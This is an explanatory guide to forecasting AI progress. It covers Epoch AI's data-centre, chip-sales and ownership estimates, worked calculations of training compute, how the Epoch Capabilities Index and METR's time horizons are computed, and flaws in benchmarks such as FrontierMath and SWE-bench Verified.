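Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this dataset explains how staff find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre has rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment outside. Because chips give off a lot of heat, the amount of cooling shows roughly how much power a building can use. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates each unit's capacity from product specifications, and uses this to estimate IT power, the most the computing equipment can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling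 towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The cooling method's estimates were between 77% and 118% of Epoch's other estimates, where it had them. But Epoch had adjusted the method using those comparisons, so errors at new sites could be larger. More generally, Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's first calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building, because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious external fans.

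Outsiders can't easily repeat the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its calculations but not detailed instructions for reading the images, and that SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells its data to companies.

The dataset's growing coverage is a bigger problem for an automatic forecast. According to 404 Media, Epoch put its coverage at 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered by November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%. The total in the file would have tripled over that year even if nobody had built anything. Growth rates should therefore come from the dated history of individual sites or from the record holders. A program also has to exclude planned capacity, because developers change their plans. Construction of the second phase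 at Fairwater, for example, stopped for a time in January 2025.

### Counting chips from sales

Sales data includes chips in the smaller sites that Epoch hasn't found. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch estimates sales for each designer. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by an average price. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and analysts put the price of its main model at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. Epoch also has to estimate how sales divide between models and, in most quarters, how much of AMD's data-centre revenue comes from AI chips.

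Epoch bases its estimate for Google on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Its estimate for Huawei relies on analysts, who disagree. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to less than 160,000 H100e. Epoch suspects that the Department counted only chips made entirely in China, but if the Department's figure is right, the true value is far below the interval.

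Amazon provides a rare chance to check Epoch's chip estimates against a company's own figure. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had deployed two to three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. It based this on two large sites built for Anthropic, which it thought held 1.3 million chips, about half the total. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, Epoch's central estimate was 1.8 times too high and the actual number was below its range. Epoch also lowered its figure for the larger site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, from an expected one million chips at the turn of the year to about 700,000. A maintainer should check whether the current sales file reflects the new figures, particularly since Epoch uses that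 file to calculate its data-centre coverage.

Adding up the designers' chips gives a rough world total of at least 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting AMD. Epoch estimates over 13 million for Nvidia and 3.7 million for Google's TPUs. Amazon's disclosed Trainium2 chips add 0.9 million, and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 adds 0.7 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* started from about 10 million in March 2025 and projected growth of 2.25x a year, which also implies about 18 million at the end of 2025.

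Epoch finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Chip counts are a poor guide to capacity because each new chip model is faster. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined capacity doubled. H100e can also understate how many AI agents the hardware can run, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Using an index that includes these factors, Epoch found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6x.

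### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't publish each company's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-owners dataset divides the revenue using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It assigns Google's own chips to Google and Amazon's to Amazon. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

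OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from these companies and others. Adding the users' file to the owners' file would therefore count many chips twice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
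| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, about a third of the world total above. A company's AI lab can use much less capacity than the company owns. Epoch estimates that Google, for example, had bought 5.0 million H100e by the end of 2025. Only about 69% was running, because installation takes up to two quarters, and DeepMind used about 46% of the running capacity. DeepMind's interval is so wide because the 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork.

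OpenAI's figure is firmer because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. To convert power into H100e, Epoch assumed that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. The mix matters a lot because, with Epoch's figures for server power, a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of the newer GB200s. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 from the power-based calculation.

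The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and capacity added late in the year could explain the difference, as could an error in OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity.

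### Capital spending and electricity

Listed companies report capital spending every quarter, so these figures are closer to direct observation than most of Epoch's. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent the most, but much of it went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of these companies reports how much of its spending goes on AI. The totals are also hard to compare, since Oracle leases its data centres and spends mostly on computing equipment, while others build their own.

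Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction and land. At that price, Meta's whole 2025 budget would have paid for at most 1.9 GW. Epoch applies the same price per watt to every site in its data-centre file, regardless of the chips or the year. The cost column is therefore the power estimate multiplied by a fixed price, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

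Spending data can also show when a hardware trend may become harder to sustain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep spending at that rate.

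Electricity figures offer a looser check on chip counts. The International Energy Agency's estimates cover all data centres, not only those used for AI, and they measure annual energy use instead of peak power. One terawatt-hour a year is an average of 0.114 GW, so data centres using 100 terawatt-hours a year would average 11.4 GW and need a higher peak capacity. For AI alone, Epoch says that chips and their facilities draw tens of gigawatts worldwide. This is consistent with the 18 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which would need roughly 20 GW of IT power at the efficiency of Nvidia's recent chips, plus power for cooling.

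### From a site's power to a training run

New Carlisle is a good site for a worked example. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave it about 1.1 GW of power, $35 billion in capital costs and the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. The cost implies that 1.1 GW is the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch usually divides facility power by 1.2 to get IT power for a large cloud company such as Amazon. It estimates that each Trainium2 chip needs 871 watts of IT power and is 0.656 times as fast as an H100. The steps are:

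IT power = 1,100 MW ÷ 1.2 = 917 MW

chips = 917 MW ÷ 871 W = 1.05 million

capacity = 1.05 million × 0.656 = 690,000 H100e

peak speed = 690,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 1.37 × 10^21 operations a second

The result matches Epoch's own figure, but this is little reassurance, since Epoch took the 871 watts from its data-centre work. To get a training run, suppose that Anthropic used the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assumed:

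training compute = 1.37 × 10^21 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Each input is uncertain. The ranges for utilisation and training time below are assumptions, and the others come from Epoch's error estimates.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 917 MW | 600–1,410 MW | 1.54 |
| H100e per megawatt | 754 | 640–900 | 1.19 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 1.29 |
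| Training time | 90 days | 60–135 days | 1.50 |

Multiplying the four factors gives 3.5, which would be the error if every input were at its extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the four factors. The combined factor here is 1.95, which gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

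That range assumes 8-bit arithmetic and exclusive use of the site. Training in 16-bit would roughly halve the total, and using half the chips for other work would halve it again, to about 1.1 × 10^27. Calculating these cases separately is better than widening the range, because a wrong assumption about the number format would shift the estimates for many sites in the same direction.

On the central assumptions, New Carlisle would need 63 days for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the size that the earlier trend implied by September 2026. A lack of hardware therefore can't explain why Epoch had no record of such a run, though the calculation doesn't show that anyone carried one out. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, so the capacity of a single site isn't a strict limit.

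Developers often train well below the limit. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a run at New Carlisle would use only 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used. But the ratio isn't a safe rule for any one company. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which would have kept all 200,000 chips in Colossus busy for 51 days.

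If a company discloses its capacity, the forecaster can estimate the share that goes to final training runs. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would perform 4.4 × 10^28 operations. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, and that share would leave 2.2 × 10^28 operations for research and development. If the final runs of released models still used about 10% of research and development compute, as in 2024, they would total about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. That is about a twentieth of the operations the hardware would perform.

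## Choosing a capability measure: benchmark collections and combined indices

Compute and chip data describe what developers put into AI systems. To measure what the systems can do, a forecaster can follow a single benchmark, a combined index or METR's time horizons. A single benchmark is the easiest to interpret, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within months or years. The best models then all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. A forecaster who wants a long trend therefore has to connect scores from different tests.

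### Where public scores come from

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub is a good starting point. Epoch runs some tests itself, with consistent settings for all models, and collects other results from outside sources. *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind Epoch's combined index. Epoch runs 13 of them, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses scores reported by AI developers for the other 14, most of which are older tests.

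Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, averages its own test results into an Intelligence Index. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on its ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test selected models and publish reports.

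| Source | Who does the testing | New results | Continuity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hub | Epoch, outside leaderboards and developers | Often on the day of release | Keeps scores for old and new versions of FrontierMath |
| Artificial Analysis | The company | Within days of major releases | Index changes version; 4.3 began in September 2026 |
| ARC Prize | The foundation | Sometimes on the day of release | Three generations of puzzles, each a separate series |
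| Chatbot Arena | Users, by voting | Continuous | Ratings depend on who votes and what they ask |
| AISI and CAISI | Government staff | Occasional reports | Separate studies of selected models |

Epoch AI has the clearest terms for reuse. According to its *Use this data*, Epoch's own results carry the same licence as its database of AI models, but results from outside projects keep their original licences, so anyone redistributing the whole file needs to check the licence of each outside source. Epoch also offers a Python library that keeps the links between models, benchmarks and scores, which are lost in the CSV files.

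An average such as the Intelligence Index is simple to understand, but a change in the mix of tests can move every score, so scores from different versions shouldn't be plotted on one trend line. Some values for older models are estimates, and one forecaster who used the company's data feed couldn't easily tell these from tested scores.

Preference ratings measure something different from the other sources. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes them as measuring how useful people find one model compared with another, for a changing set of questions. A model can gain votes by writing more pleasantly, even if it can't do harder work than before.

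The government reports are too irregular for an automatic update, but they can provide evidence other sources lack. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Costa singles out CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro because it controlled the software around the models and the amount of text they could generate, used unpublished tasks, and reported costs.

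### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

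This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0% to 100% in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

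A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best match all the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any relationship between the index and time or compute comes from the scores.

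Benchmark scores don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

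In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch AI now publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The Bayesian model allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points when an AI model's expected score is 50%, they vary by 6 points when its expected score is 90%.

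Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing. On a test with four options per question, random answers get 25%, so a score of 40% becomes 20%. Epoch AI also uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. The current method requires each model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative.

### An example with three models

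Suppose that models A, B and C have taken two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, with some results missing.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 50% |
| B | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| C | – | 50% | 50% |

A simple average would rate all three equally. To use the logistic formula, rearrange it so that a score p gives

α × (C − D) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and fix the scale by putting A at 130 and B at 150. A got 50% on Easy, so Easy's difficulty is 130. B got 73%, for which the right-hand side is about 1. B is 20 points above Easy's difficulty, so Easy's slope is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05.

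B connects the two benchmarks because it took both. Its 27% on Hard gives a value of about −1. If Hard has the same slope as Easy, B is 20 points below Hard's difficulty, so that difficulty is 170. C got 50% on Hard, so C is also at 170. That puts C 40 points above A, although the two models never took the same test.

But a slope steeper than 0.05 for Hard would fit the scores equally well, with C closer to B. Suppose someone tests A on Hard and it gets 5%, which gives a value of about −3. The value rises from −3 to −1 over the 20 points between A and B, so the slope is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. That puts B only 10 points below Hard's difficulty, so the difficulty drops to 160. C also drops to 160, even though nobody has retested it.

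### Why old scores change

Each benchmark in the real index has results from many models, so one new result usually has a much smaller effect. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in the edition Epoch AI published in September 2026. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between the same editions. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 0.9-point drop equals about three and a half weeks of progress.

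New evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 affects every other model's score, because Epoch holds those two models' scores fixed. In Ho and colleagues' original units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which would put o1 at 141.2 on the published scale. If new results raised GPT-5 to 2.67 and nothing else changed, o1 would fall to 140.9. A model at 160 would fall by 0.7, because it is further from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score.

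Changes in Epoch's method can have larger effects. An older edition scored each reasoning setting separately and put GPT-5 nano at 138.8 on its high setting. The September edition has a single entry for GPT-5 nano, at 141.1. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* used GPT-5 on its medium setting as the upper fixed point, which has since changed. A forecaster should replace the whole table with each update, because adding only the new rows would mix different scales.

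The published intervals also depend on the fixed points. In the September edition, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in its frontier series, was 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of progress. Part of this uncertainty comes from the scale and affects all the newest models together, so overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean their ranking is uncertain.

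Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This makes the scale easier to interpret, but METR's time horizons are also one of the 59 benchmarks used to fit the index, so the ECI and METR's data are not fully independent evidence of faster progress.

### What one number leaves out

A single capability score can't show that a model is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues compared the benchmark results predicted from such a score with the actual results, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch found the same pattern of strong coding with weaker vision and maths, which he called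 "Claudiness". Still, on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, the single score explained 81% of the variation on average.

Splitting a capability index into parts gives more detail but leaves less data for each part. Epoch now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model four scores. By its estimates, the best models had passed every human group in the comparison in scientific knowledge and were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, where an AI acts over many steps. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But four of the ten runs of its statistical model reached a different solution, which moved some projected dates by months or years.

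The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it twice the weight, although the questions would be the same. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones because the two sets have too few results in common to connect them reliably.

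**Saturation.** Combining benchmarks extends the range of the index, but it still needs tests that are hard enough for the newest models. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch maintains, shows how quickly such tests can become too easy. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

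Epoch tests models on 41 private Tier 4 problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. With a slope of 0.1, one fewer correct answer would lower the capability implied by the score by 7 points, about six months of progress. Epoch's Bayesian model would give such a score only about a tenth as much weight as one near 50%, which limits the effect of a single answer but means that the test adds little information about the best models. When nearly all models score close to zero on a new, very hard benchmark, the scores also provide little information for the fit, and Ho and colleagues think it tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

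**Contamination and selective reporting.** A model can score well by remembering the answers if test questions were in its training data. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. This doesn't stop developers from training for the tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the leading closed ones.

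A score also depends on the test set-up, which includes the instructions, the tools, the amount of text a model may generate and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, is an extreme example. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

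The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models' scores, such as the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 got in July. This is the right score for a trend because the set-up stays the same. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what the model could do with software designed for it. A program that took the highest available score would switch from 62.7% to 99.9% and record a jump that had nothing to do with a new model.

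ARC-AGI-3 is not among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so this case doesn't affect the index. But if Epoch added the benchmark, the choice of harness would matter, because Epoch takes each model's best result. With the slope Epoch gives for ARC-AGI, the two scores would imply capabilities 30 points apart, or about two years of progress.

### Faulty questions

Epoch AI advertised FrontierMath as a set of problems that expert mathematicians had written and checked. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the 12 June update, which followed a human review, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

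| FrontierMath | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

For models tested on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new score. Many models have scores only on the old version, and Epoch adjusts these before including them in the ECI. It found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so it treats 57% as the maximum score. An original score of 40% therefore becomes 70%. This is better than treating the faulty problems as too hard for the model, but it assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem.

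Another weakness, which corrections can't fix, is that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so other developers haven't had the same opportunity to study the problems.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, had similar problems. Automated tests decide whether a model's code solves each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

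The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it had picked because models struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If the tests for those 82 tasks rejected every correct solution and the other tasks were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off there might have concluded that AI had stopped getting better at coding. A higher score would not necessarily have shown better coding ability either, since a model could pass a flawed test by remembering the expected solution.

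Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026 but still lists it among the benchmarks in the ECI. Because the fit includes 58 other benchmarks, errors in SWE-bench Verified affect the ECI less than they would affect a forecast based on that benchmark alone. Including many benchmarks doesn't protect the index in the same way from a problem that affects many of them at once, such as training on test questions.

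### How reliable are item-response models?

The main argument for item-response models is that the available scores are incomplete and the gaps are not random. Developers tend to test new models on hard benchmarks, which can make an older model with easier tests look better on average. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses simulated data to show that simple averages become less accurate as more scores are missing and the tests differ more in difficulty, while an item-response model recovers the true ranking. But the simulated data came from an item-response model, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions are correct, not that they are correct for real AI systems.

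*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also provides some evidence from real tests. It covers 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Its item response models could predict performance on the full set from 1–3% of the questions, which suggests that the method captures real patterns in the answers and could make testing much cheaper.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest warning about using item response theory on AI benchmarks. Psychologists designed its standard tools for exams in which many people answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually have few models and far more questions, and the models may fall into clusters. Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of fitting item response models in simulations based on six widely used benchmarks, under 18,000 conditions.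 They found that classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

The ECI avoids part of this problem because it uses average scores on 59 benchmarks instead of results on thousands of questions. Epoch also fits it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, one of the slower methods, and doesn't assume that capabilities follow a normal distribution. But the index has little data at the frontier, where only a few models do well on the hardest tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the extreme case, in which every model above a certain level passes a question and every model below it fails. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and the data can't show how far apart the two groups are.

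Even a well-fitted statistical model may not measure what a forecaster wants to measure. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because some questions count for more than others. The plain percentage is better for finding what share of a fixed set of tasks AI can do, while the ECI is more useful for following progress over several years, as individual tests are introduced and dropped.

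The index is less dependable for detecting a change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of improvement and found that they could detect it with the index within two to three months under moderate noise, but the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On the real data, the procedure detected a 1.95-fold acceleration around April 2024.

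Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later compared four measures. The ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index showed strong evidence of faster progress, but the fourth did not. A forecaster using only the fourth could have projected slower progress, even with equally up-to-date data.

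## Using METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so a forecaster can compare it directly with a target such as a month-long project. The Epoch Capabilities Index can show that one AI model is ahead of another, but not what work either could do. The time horizon is noisy, though, because it depends on a few hundred tasks, and the newest AI models can already do some of the hardest ones.

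### How METR measures a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. They consist of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

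METR times people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. In a note of March 2026, METR gave eight attempts as typical, while its main page says six. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

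success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. A task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1 ÷ √n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

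A 50% horizon reflects an AI's average success on tasks of about that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of two-hour tasks could therefore have led to a quite different score.

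### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1 ÷ β)

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example because its two horizons were so far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.585, and the conversion is

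80% horizon = 289 minutes × (1/4)^(1 ÷ 0.585) = 289 × 0.0935 = 27 minutes

With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, so you need to know the slope to convert one horizon into the other.

The Decoder noted that 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, and concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. The curve may explain part of the gap, because it has only two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately. If an AI model succeeds on more of the very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. In a post that METR published about nine months later, one of the original paper's main authors made this point and described the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought".

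Time horizons at higher success rates can't currently be measured reliably. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the AI's abilities. According to the same post, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### How large the errors are

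METR's March 2026 note estimates how much the main sources of error matter for recent AI models.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also wide |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
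| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Usually lower for recent models |

METR's published intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the shape of the fitted curve or the noise in human completion times. The intervals are wide enough to include the results of most reasonable alternative analyses. But these alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizon, so forecasters who treat the published value as the middle of the range are probably using a slightly high estimate.

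METR considers **task selection** the most important source of error. The original suite had about 170 tasks, but only 14 took people between one and four hours. The Decoder, citing a critique by Shashwat Goel, complained that the test covers only 14 samples, which is the count for this range alone. The range mattered most in 2025 because it contained the horizons of leading models such as o3 and GPT-5, so a few lucky or unlucky results there could change a model's horizon a lot.

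METR largely shares this concern. The paper's co-author writes in the post that the number of tasks was fine at first but was becoming a problem, because METR lacked tasks longer than two hours. The co-author defends the original paper by arguing that its goal was to estimate the long-run growth rate, not the exact horizon of any one model. Because the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths, errors in one part of the range have little effect on that rate. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models.

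**The shape of the curve.** A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. AI models sometimes fail these tasks anyway, and the fit can only account for such failures by flattening the whole curve. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all of its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

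METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Of these, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. If METR adopted this curve, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two would grow at the same rate. A forecaster shouldn't count them as two pieces of evidence.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. With three successful attempts at a task, the factor of 3 falls to about 1.8. But most of the longest tasks have no human times.

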